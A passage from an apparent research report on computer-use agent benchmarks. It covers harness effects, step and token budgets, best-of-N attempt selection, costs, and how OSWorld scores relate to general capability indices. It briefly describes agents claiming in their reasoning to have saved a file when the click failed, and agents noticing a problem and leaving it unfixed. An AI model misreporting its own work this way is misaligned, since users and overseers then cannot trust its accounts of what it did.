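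Such faults also occur outside Anthropic. Aggarwal and colleagues built a test program that records every click and keystroke it receives and compares them with what the harness was supposed to send. They found several input errors in widely used computer-use tools. A model can choose the right action and still fail if the harness sends the wrong keystroke, and its score will then understate its ability.

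### When an added tool lowers the score

Giving an agent more tools can also make it worse. *Qwen-CUA* reports an experiment in which the agent could use a command line as well as the screen on MyPCBench, a test of personal-assistant tasks.

| Model | Score, screen only | Score with command line | Turns, screen only | Turns with command line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.7 | 51.6 | 41.8 | 69.3 | 53.4 |
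| Qwen-CUA | 58.7 | 55.1 | 63.6 | 49.1 |

Both models finished in about 23% fewer turns, but their scores fell. The developers believe the models had not learned when to use the command line and when the screen. They expect training on both together to recover the lost points while keeping the runs short, but they have not yet shown this.

The way the test awards points may also contribute. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes 184 tasks on a desktop with 17 imitation websites, all filled with one fictional user's data. A model grades each attempt from its screenshots and list of actions. Many tasks require a visible result, such as a moved card on a project board. An agent that finds the right answer by reading the data through the command line, and then stops, can still fail.

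When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a command line without advice, its partial-credit score fell by about 24 points in a preliminary run. They then added a short instruction to the harness to use the command line for reading and calculating, and the screen for doing what the user asked. With this advice, it scored 54.1%, 3.6 points more than with the screen alone, so the instruction made a difference of more than 25 points. The share of tasks it completed in full also rose, from 23.9% with the screen alone to 29.3%.

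The advice did not help every model. With similar guidance, the partial-credit score of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters fell from 20.2% to 7.0%. The model often mixed up the formats for the two tools and issued commands that the harness could not carry out. Fan and colleagues similarly found that extra tools helped the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason but harmed the other version.

OSWorld does not penalise agents for using code instead of the screen, so giving a model a command line could raise its score there but lower it on MyPCBench.

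A harness can help or hurt the same model on the same test. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, on their 50 OSWorld tasks, both through a simple direct connection and in OpenAI's Codex harness.

| Reasoning effort | Direct connection | Codex harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 61.8% in 74 seconds | 75.6% in 145 seconds |
| Medium | 75.6% in 119 seconds | 67.6% in 189 seconds |
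| High | 81.6% in 161 seconds | 79.6% in 325 seconds |

Codex raised the score by 13.8 points at low reasoning effort and lowered it by 8.0 at medium effort. The difference at high effort is too small to interpret. Perhaps Codex supplied some of the planning that the model skipped at low effort and interfered with the model's own planning at medium effort, but the experiment does not test this explanation. Comparing harnesses at a single reasoning setting can therefore mislead.

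### Do later models absorb the gains?

A separate grounding model and the ability to run code added 33 points to o3, but Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% without either, so they did not directly cause the 74-point rise since April 2024. Repairs to the developer's own harness, like Anthropic's, may still account for about five or six of those points.

Single models have usually caught up with the best harnesses within weeks. The table uses dates from Yutori's and Steel.dev's lists.

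| System with a special harness | Score and date | Single model that matched it | Score and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoAct-1 | 60.8%, 4 August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4%, 29 September 2025 |
| Agent S3, best of ten attempts | 72.6%, 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7%, 5 February 2026 |
| HIPPO with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5%, 25 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0%, 5 March 2026 |
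| Pointer with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6%, 21 May 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0%, June 2026 |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2%, 25 July 2026 | None by October 2026 | – |

The new models could have caught up without absorbing the harness's functions. If they did absorb them, the same harness would also add less to a newer model, which is consistent with the VLAA-GUI results. With the same grounding model, VLAA-GUI added 8.6 points to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 72.7% natively and 77.4% in VLAA-GUI. The gain may have shrunk partly because Opus 4.6 had fewer tasks left to solve, and neither native score comes from the revised harness.

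A model could plausibly absorb a harness's gains, because developers can train it to do what the harness once did. GPT-6 Astra finds small targets far more accurately than the grounding models that helped o3, and EvoCUA learned during training to check its work before finishing. Han and colleagues suggest speeding this up by training a single model on VLAA-GUI's checked trajectories. The harness would then improve the next model even if that model ran without it.

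A harness may add more on longer tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, StateAct seemed to help the stronger of two Claude models more, whereas absorption would lead us to expect it to help the weaker one more. StateAct's written plans and summaries address a problem that rarely arises in OSWorld's short tasks.

A harness can also give a model access that training can't replace. A model can learn to click accurately or to notice that it is stuck, but it can't run a script if the harness offers only a mouse and keyboard, or look up a new program's manual without web access. Running code may have helped the Intelligence-Indeed Agent outscore Claude Fable 5. The agent leads by about 15 tasks, but the harness's contribution to that lead is unknown because the maintainers' list does not name the underlying model or give its native score.

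## What do more steps, more tokens and repeated attempts buy?

A harness like VLAA-GUI raises a score partly by making more model calls per task. Developers can also use more computation without changing the harness by raising the step limit, letting the model write more reasoning tokens before each action, or running several complete attempts and having a judge choose one. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) calls the first two methods sequential scaling, because each piece of work builds on the last, and the third parallel scaling. On OSWorld, raising the step limit has added up to 20 points to one model's score. Running ten attempts has added about seven points, and extra reasoning has added about three for a strong recent model.

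### Step limits

The maintainers tested several models at three limits, and Yutori reproduces the results.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

Most of the gain from allowing more steps comes before 50 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 15.2 points between 15 and 50 steps and only 4.8 between 50 and 100. Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower beyond 50 steps, but the drop is about nine tasks and each score comes from a single run, so it could easily be chance.

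OSWorld's tasks are short, but agents also use steps to wait for windows, scroll and undo mistakes, so a 15-step limit cuts off many attempts, while a 100-step limit rarely does. *Qwen-CUA* reports an average of 14.2 steps per task for an agent that was allowed 100. Raising the limit therefore adds few steps on most tasks, because the agent stops when it marks the task as finished.

On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the limit matters far more. Yutori lists partial completion at three limits.

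| Model | Actions per turn | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Navigator n2 | Several | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 points from the first 150 extra steps and 9.3 from the next 200. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing, partly because the limit counts turns and the model can issue several actions in one turn. It used about 95 turns per task when allowed 500. Its binary completion stayed near 14% at all three limits, so it usually gave up or finished incorrectly rather than running out of turns.

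### Why newer models use extra steps better

Extra steps help only if the agent is still on a path that can succeed, so they help accurate agents more. Suppose a task requires 60 correct actions in a row. No agent can complete it within a 15-step limit. If the limit is raised to 100 steps, an agent that gets each action right 95% of the time completes the task in about 5% of attempts, while one that gets each action right 99% of the time completes it in about 55%.

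Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which gives newer models a second advantage. An agent that notices a failed click can use its remaining steps to try another method, while one that doesn't will repeat the click or carry on from the wrong screen. Longer visual memory probably helps too. These explanations fit the table, but none of the runs isolates their effects.

Even recent models make little use of this second advantage. *OSWorld 2.0* classifies what five models did during their attempts, and recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's budget. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. A higher limit doesn't help an agent that stops too early, and the paper describes agents that submit an expense claim without checking its fields, or notice a problem and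 leave it alone.

### Reasoning tokens

The clearest evidence on the effect of tokens comes from running one model at different reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.0% on OSWorld-Verified with about 3,600 output tokens per task and 83.3% with about 21,800. With six times as many tokens, it failed 12 fewer tasks, a reduction of about a sixth. That difference is within the variation that other researchers have seen between identical runs, though a gain is plausible. Weaker models may benefit more. In the 50-task speed tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna's partial-credit score was about 20 points higher at high reasoning effort than at low.

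Some models also need far fewer tokens than others to reach the same score. Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% with about 3,600 tokens per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower with six times as many. Training can therefore replace some of the reasoning a model would otherwise do during the task.

On OSWorld 2.0, higher scores have mostly come with many more tokens. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks with about 37,000 tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% with 150,000, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% with 224,000. *OSWorld 2.0* estimates that each additional percentage point near the top of this range requires 25,000 to 30,000 more tokens per task. But these results come from three different models, so they can't predict what GPT-5.5 would score with 224,000 tokens. Qwen-CUA-Max is an exception to the trend because it completed 21.2% with only 135,000 tokens, while the smaller Qwen-CUA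 used 245,000 to complete 18.5%.

The paper also concludes that extra inference raises partial completion but not binary completion. That fits GPT-5.5's results at higher step limits, but not the comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-5.5 on partial completion and 7.6 points higher on binary completion.

A long attempt can also be a sign that an agent is struggling. On OSWorld 2.0, Qwen-CUA averaged about 161,000 tokens on tasks where it earned any credit and 245,000 across all tasks, so it used more tokens, on average, on tasks where it earned none.

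### How Agent S3 chooses among attempts

An agent often fails a task that it could complete on another try. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, exploited this with a best-of-N method for their Agent S3 harness:

1. The agent makes N attempts at the task, each on its own virtual machine with the same starting state.
2. For every action, a vision-language model compares the screenshots before and after it and writes down what changed. For a click, it also receives a marker at the click position and an enlarged picture of the area around the pointer.
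3. The system joins these facts into a short account of the attempt and adds the first and last screenshots.
4. A judge model reads all N accounts together. It has to cite and contrast specific facts, and then it picks one attempt.
5. The result of that attempt becomes the agent's answer.

The accounts record what happened on the screen, which may differ from what the agent believed. If the agent tries to click "Save" and misses, it may still write in its reasoning that it saved the file, but the account should show that nothing changed.

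With ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini, this method scored 60.2%, compared with 56.0% when the judge received only screenshots and 56.8% when each screenshot had a caption. Comparing attempts also worked better than grading them separately. Separate grading did little better than the average attempt, and its results got worse as the number of attempts approached ten.

With GPT-5, the score rose from 62.6% for one attempt to 69.9% for ten. The scores below for two to five attempts come from a separate comparison with an unnamed model, but they are consistent with the GPT-5 scores.

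| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 62.6% | 64.7% | 66.1% | 68.0% | 66.9% | 69.9% |

Doubling the number of attempts added about 2.2 points on average. The gain also depended on the step limit. With 50 steps per attempt, ten attempts raised GPT-5's score by only 2.4 points, from 61.1% to 63.5%. When the total number of steps was small, one long attempt did better than several short ones.

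Yutori lists a score of 66.0% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. Four attempts by Opus 4.5 scored 69.9%. Yutori also lists 72.6% for Opus 4.5 with ten attempts, but some of those attempts were GPT-5's, so the 6.6-point difference from single attempts is not a gain for Opus 4.5 alone.

Mixing models helps because they fail on different tasks. With four attempts, GPT-5 alone solved 74.7% of tasks at least once and Opus 4.5 alone solved 74.5%, while two attempts from each solved 79.1%. Adding Gemini 3 and GPT-5 Mini raised this to 80.5%, but the attempts the judge chose scored only 68.4%, compared with 71.6% for the two-model mixture.

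### Pass@k as a ceiling

Pass@k is the highest score a judge could reach by choosing among k attempts at each task. For example, an agent might always solve 50 of 100 tasks, solve another 30 half the time and never solve the other 20.

- One attempt solves 65 on average: the 50 certain tasks and half of the 30 mixed ones.
- Ten attempts with a perfect judge solve about 80, because nearly every mixed task has at least one success.
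- Ten attempts with a judge that is right on three quarters of the mixed tasks solve 72.5.
- Ten attempts with a random choice solve 65, the same as one attempt.

The agent never solves the 20 impossible tasks, however many attempts it makes. Two attempts with a perfect judge would also solve 72.5 tasks, so in this example perfecting the judge helps as much as adding eight attempts.

In Agent S3's published results, GPT-5 attempted each of 361 tasks ten times. It had both successes and failures on 159 of them, and the judge chose a successful attempt for 78.4% of those. From these figures and the overall scores, we can infer that GPT-5 solved about 128 tasks every time and never solved about 74. Choosing at random would have picked a successful attempt for about 62% of the mixed tasks, so the judge achieved a little over two fifths of the gain over random choice that a perfect judge would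 have.

The researchers inspected the 35 mixed tasks on which the judge seemed to be wrong and decided that OSWorld's checker was at fault in most of them. This raised their estimate of the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. But they rechecked only the apparent errors, and some of the judgements that seemed correct may have been wrong too. In eight of the 12 remaining errors, the account of the attempt was false. In one of these, the model recorded a colour setting of −17 as 17. The other four errors involved attempts that used code. The judge tended to prefer a long series of visible actions to a script that did everything in one step, even when only the script had worked.

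Using a stronger model to describe and judge the attempts can also raise the score. Qwen3-VL-30B averaged 33.3% in single attempts. With ten attempts, it scored 40.9% when it also wrote the accounts and judged them. When GPT-5 did both instead, the score on the same ten attempts was 51.5%, so more than half of the 18-point gain over single attempts depended on a stronger model than the one doing the tasks.

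Other kinds of agents show the same gap between the tasks they can solve in repeated attempts and those for which a judge can pick out a correct attempt. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that every selection method fell short of pass@k, even with GPT-5 as the judge. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) likewise finds that the remaining room for improvement is in selecting attempts, not generating more of them.

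Letting the judge inspect the computer's final state, as well as a record of the attempt, may help. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that restoring a machine for each inspection is slow, and that repeating the agent's actions may produce a different result. It restricts the judge to actions that read files and websites without changing them, so several inspections can run on one machine.

### Variation caused by unclear instructions

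Attempts at the same task differ partly because some instructions are ambiguous. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the checkers require. GPT-5's average score in the Agent S3 harness rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, a larger gain than it had made from ten attempts with the original wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 2.9 points, perhaps because it was already better at guessing the intended meaning.

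Best-of-N can exploit this ambiguity if different attempts follow different readings, but the judge has to guess which reading the checker accepts. The instructions for Agent S3's judge include rules that may match what OSWorld's checkers require, such as preserving a spreadsheet's layout and closing Chrome's settings tab. Best-of-N with three attempts also raised GPT-5's score on other benchmarks, from 50.2% to 56.6% on WindowsAgentArena and from 68.1% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld.

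The reliability study also tested retries instead of selection. After a failure, the agent was told that it had failed and could try again up to five times.

| Model | One attempt | Retries, told only of failure | Retries, told what was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Every model improved more when it received an explanation of its error than when it could only retry. But the simulated user who gave these explanations could see the checker's results, while a real user would first have to find the mistake.

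### Cost per solved task

An average Agent S3 attempt with GPT-5 cost $0.72. Writing the account cost $0.11, and judging ten attempts cost $0.03. If each attempt needs its own account at that price, ten attempts cost about $8.33 per task. The cost per solved task, which is the cost per task divided by the success rate, rises from about $1.15 with one attempt to $11.90 with ten. Ten attempts solved only 7.3 more tasks per hundred than one attempt did, so each additional solved task cost about $100.

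Running the attempts in parallel saves time but not money. Even then, writing and comparing the accounts added about 11 minutes to an attempt that took 15 minutes on average, although writing the accounts while the agent works could reduce this delay.

Single attempts on OSWorld 2.0 are already expensive. The table shows the paper's cost per task divided by binary completion for some of the models tested.

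| Model | Cost per task | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per turn | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per turn | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per turn | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per turn | $22.30 | 8.3% | $269 |
| MiniMax M3, one action per turn | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 |

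MiniMax M3 cost the least per completed task, but it completed only five of the 108 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $38.80 more per task than Opus 4.7 and completed 2.4 more tasks per hundred, or about $1,600 for each additional completed task. That estimate is very rough because the two models differed by only two or three completed tasks. These figures also exclude the cost of finding and fixing the agents' mistakes.

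### Tasks that cannot be repeated

Best-of-N requires several attempts from the same starting state, with only one taking effect. This is easy to arrange on a test machine, but on a person's own computer, ten attempts at sending an invoice could send ten invoices. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that separate virtual machines don't solve this if they share an e-mail account or a shopping basket.

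A possible solution is to simulate the attempts. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), a model predicts the result of each action, another agent uses these predictions to complete one or more simulated attempts, and the system carries out only the attempt with the best predicted outcome. On AppWorld, which tests agents that use apps through code, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 52.3% with one simulated attempt to 59.5% with four and 65.3% with sixteen. Desktop work would probably be harder to simulate because the model would have to predict whole screens and the contents of unopened files.

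### Newer models in a single attempt

Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in one attempt, 16 points more than GPT-5 scored ten months earlier when a judge picked the best of ten attempts. GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, so it would still have scored lower with a perfect judge. Newer models must be solving tasks that GPT-5 almost never solved, and solving the rest more consistently.

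No system above 72.6% on Yutori's list of verified results used repeated attempts, so best-of-N did not contribute directly to the highest scores, although developers use repeated attempts in training. Best-of-N could still raise a newer model's score, but OSWorld has little room for improvement left, given that about a tenth of its tasks have serious errors. OSWorld 2.0 has much more room for improvement, but ten attempts at Claude Opus 4.8's prices would cost over $700 per task, and the judge would have to compare ten accounts, each covering hundreds of actions.

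## Do computer-use scores follow general model capability?

Claude Fable 5 beats GPT-5 at operating a desktop, and it is also well ahead on an index that combines 59 benchmarks, few of which involve using a screen. This suggests that one general factor may account for most of the differences between leading models, and that OSWorld scores rose because all scores rose. If so, a forecaster could ignore most of the details of computer-use training and follow general progress.

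Researchers test this idea using a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The simplest check is the correlation between two columns, which is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Researchers also use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could reproduce the whole table. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the larger a factor's "loading" on a benchmark, the more of the variation in that benchmark's scores the factor accounts for. Principal component analysis, a similar method, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

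### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number for general capability, using an approach from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all three values from the whole table at once, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary,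 and Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A single index of general capability fits model rankings on most benchmarks well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks, and of 0.90 between rankings on a benchmark and on the index. But the correlation with the index was only 0.46 for the worst-fitting benchmark. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from different years inflates these figures, because a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any benchmark.

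The timing also fits the hypothesis. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, the month OSWorld appeared. But this speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, and developers have used both to improve computer use directly.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Gemini 3's release in late 2025, applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. The first component explains about half of the variation in those scores, and all its weights are positive, so it looks like general capability.

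OSWorld stands out more in the second component, which describes how models differ once general capability is removed. The benchmarks with the largest weights are:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Playing a factory-building game | 0.33 |
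| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

A model with a high value on this component is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its general capability. Claude models have the five highest values and OpenAI models have the five lowest, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". This pattern probably arose because Anthropic put more effort into agents than its rivals did.

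This is weak evidence, though. The second component is only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. Epoch AI included models with at least eight scores but does not state how many models that was, and it estimated each model's missing scores from the five most similar models. If few OpenAI models had an OSWorld score, much of the contrast between the two companies could come from those estimates. Computer-use training also can't be the only cause of Claudiness, because the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the second-highest value and came out four months before Anthropic's first public trial of computer use.

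### Other factor analyses

Other researchers have found a similar general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component explained 90% across 19 models and five tests. Even so, the correlation between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, was only 0.04. Two abilities therefore may not rise together, even when there is a dominant general factor.

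In the most careful test, *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the data. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the differences in models' scores on this factor.

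Zhu then tested whether the four work-related benchmarks measure something the others don't. They did not form a separate factor under the rule chosen in advance. But when Zhu predicted the scores on one of them from the other eleven benchmarks, three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a single average. Three factors did better than the average with the best-fitting prediction methods but worse with two others.

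So one number captures most of the differences between models on agent-like work, though the remaining differences contain a little useful information. Zhu's data include no test of operating a screen, so they can't be used to check Epoch AI's finding about OSWorld.

### Eight models under the same settings

OSWorld's maintainers have tested eight general models that also have scores in one version of Epoch AI's index. Yutori lists the results, all from runs with 100 steps and no added coding tools. The prediction in the table comes from a straight line fitted to every model except o3.

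| Model | Index | OSWorld score | Predicted score | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 35.6% | 43.1% | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 41.4% | 44.3% | −2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 62.9% | 55.8% | +7.1 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 23.0% | 56.4% | −33.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.4 | 63.3% | 59.7% | +3.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 73.1% | 67.4% | +5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153.4 | 72.1% | 72.4% | −0.3 |
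| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 86.0% | 91.7% | −5.7 |

The correlation between index and OSWorld scores is 0.80 with o3 and 0.95 without it. Without o3, each extra point on the index is associated with about 2.5 more points on OSWorld. The fitted line comes within about five points of developers' reported scores for three models not used to fit it: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

But the correlation of 0.80 comes from only eight models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96. Five of the eight are Claude models, and the index values are uncertain by several points. The comparison is also slightly circular, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 among the tests used to calculate the index.

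A bigger problem is that release date predicts OSWorld scores even better than the index does, with a correlation of 0.95 including o3 and 0.97 excluding it. These results therefore can't show that general capability matters more than anything else that improved over the same 16 months, including computer-use training.

Comparing models from the same period reduces this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out within three months of one another in early 2025, and o3 had the highest index value but the lowest OSWorld score. The OSWorld scores of the four models from 2026 follow the index much more closely, although Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a lower index value. The match may be closer because developers had by then begun to train most leading general models to operate screens.

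The comparison also leaves out the agents most likely to differ from the pattern, because specialised agents such as Holo3 are not in Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, and it notes that highly specialised models may receive low values even if they are very capable in their own field.

Qwen-CUA may be as large an exception as o3, but in the opposite direction. It scored 86.2% on OSWorld. Alibaba may have built it from Qwen3.5 Plus, which is the same size and has an index value of 147.0. In that case, the line would predict a score of about 56%.

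### EvoCUA's loss on general tests

EvoCUA is direct evidence that computer-use scores can rise without a rise in general capability. Xue and colleagues tested their agents on several general benchmarks, including MMMU (university-level questions about images), MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU) and MathVista (math problems with pictures). The table gives scores before and after training.

| Starting model | OSWorld | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista |
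| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 41.0 → 56.7 | 78.1 → 68.1 | 68.1 → 59.2 | 85.9 → 80.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 30.6 → 46.1 | 74.1 → 62.1 | 60.4 → 53.3 | 81.4 → 75.8 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0 → about 56 | 60.7 → 59.2 | 43.0 → 46.5 | 70.9 → 69.4 |

Both Qwen3-VL models gained more than 15 points on OSWorld and lost at least 10 points on MMMU. Xue and colleagues blame the MMMU losses on the general examples they mixed into the training data. They had prepared these examples for OpenCUA-72B and, for lack of time, reused them for Qwen3-VL. The examples contained no long reasoning, but Alibaba had trained the Qwen3-VL models to reason at length. After the training, the 32-billion-parameter model's answers on general tests shrank from an average of 3,620 tokens to 2,514.

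This explanation is plausible. The model's score hardly changed (85.5 to 85.4) on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images and needs less reasoning. OpenCUA-72B, which the data suited, also kept its general scores. But Xue and colleagues had not yet retrained the Qwen3-VL models on better examples, so the explanation remains untested. They also took these models' original general scores from other reports, so differences in test settings could account for part of the drop.

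EvoCUA-32B might have kept its MMMU score with better general data, so this case does not prove that learning to use a computer damages other abilities. It also does not show that general capability is irrelevant, since the model already had most of its final OSWorld score before this training.

A model can improve greatly on OSWorld without improving on general tests. OpenCUA-72B is the clearer example because it gained about 11 points on OSWorld while its general scores stayed almost the same. It also scored about 15 points higher than the original Qwen3-VL-32B on OSWorld but 19 points lower on MMMU, and no single factor could produce both differences.

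### Why a strong correlation would not settle the cause

Computer-use scores could rise with mathematics and coding scores even if nothing a model learned in one field helped it in another. Suppose each laboratory had to pay for progress in each field separately, and all laboratories divided their budgets in the same way. The laboratory with the largest budget would have the best model in every field, and the scores would be almost perfectly correlated, even though better mathematics would not cause better computer use.

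Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. But that spending would also fit the deep world if reinforcement learning on one kind of task improves performance on others.

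The example is probably close to reality, because the labs with the best general models also have the most money for agent training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba all build general models and train agents. Much of the computer-use training is also part of training the general models, as with Qwen3-VL, so even comparing models before any specialised training does not isolate general capability.

An experiment could separate the effects of general capability and computer-use training by giving the same training to models of different general capability, and different amounts of it to copies of the same model. EvoCUA's results come close to this for small open models, but nobody outside the leading laboratories can run the experiment on the best closed models.

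### Planning and clicking

OpenAI's models offer a partial test, because some harnesses use another model to do the clicking, which o3 did inaccurately. With that help, o3 and GPT-5 both scored about as well as their general capability would suggest. The line predicts 56% for o3, which scored between 51% and 56%. For GPT-5, which has an index value of 150, it predicts about 64%. GPT-5 scored 63.4% in the GTA1 harness and averaged 62.6% in Agent S3.

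The close match is partly luck, since the harnesses differ in other ways and these are only two models. But it suggests that general capability predicts performance well on the parts of OSWorld that involve deciding what to do, such as interpreting an ambiguous instruction, planning the steps and writing a script. These skills matter a lot on OSWorld because code can often replace clicking there, as Epoch AI found.

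Targeted training better predicts whether a model can turn those decisions into accurate actions, notice that a click has failed and stop at the right time. It also seems to matter more on long workflows, since the specially trained Qwen-CUA's lead over the general model Qwen3.7 is proportionally much larger on OSWorld 2.0 than on OSWorld.

The index should therefore predict a new general model's OSWorld score to within about eight points if the developer has trained the model to operate screens. The prediction could be wrong by 30 points or more for a specialised agent or a general model without that training.

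## Which gains can be repeated, and at what cost?

Specialised training seems to have raised Qwen-CUA's OSWorld score about 30 points above what its general capability would predict. Whether developers can keep making gains like this depends on which improvements they can repeat and how much each repetition costs.

### A test for repeatable gains

A gain is repeatable if doubling the same input again would raise the score further. Gains from adding or fixing a part that now works happen only once.

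The gain from adding a missing action to an agent cannot be repeated. In many programs, for example, a triple click selects a whole line or paragraph, so adding one to an agent that lacks it can help on every task that needs it. EvoCUA made a one-time gain of this kind, 4.84 points, by completing its action set.

Anthropic's repair of its zoom tool also produced a one-time gain, but the company raised the token limit at the same time and could raise it again. Developers may find other faults in their harnesses, but they can fix each one only once.

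Whether raising the step limit again brings further gains depends on the length of the tasks. On OSWorld, most of the benefit comes before 50 steps. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) introduced a test of 200 much longer tasks, each in a different program. Gemini 3 Flash completed 2.0% of them with a limit of 50 steps, 6.5% with 200, 7.5% with 500 and 11.5% with 2,000. Raising the limit therefore keeps helping until the agent has enough steps to finish, or until it gives up or gets stuck.

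Gains from better grounding could be repeated for years, but GPT-6 Astra has now scored 93.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so scores on that test can improve by at most about six more points.

Training on more tasks is the most repeatable source of gains, provided that the tasks are new to the agent and neither too easy nor too hard. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell training environments. Several wanted tasks that a model completes at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore become too easy to be useful as the agent improves, but the programs and websites they use can be reused for new tasks.

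In *Gym-Anything*, a 2-billion-parameter model's average score rose by about 3.5 points each time the training data doubled. The gain was similar whether the new data came from more programs or from more tasks in the same programs. Each doubling requires as much new data as has already been used, so another ten points at this rate would take about seven times as much data. The rate may not hold, since *Gym-Anything* measured only two doublings and EvoCUA's gains shrank as its data grew.

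### The cost of practice

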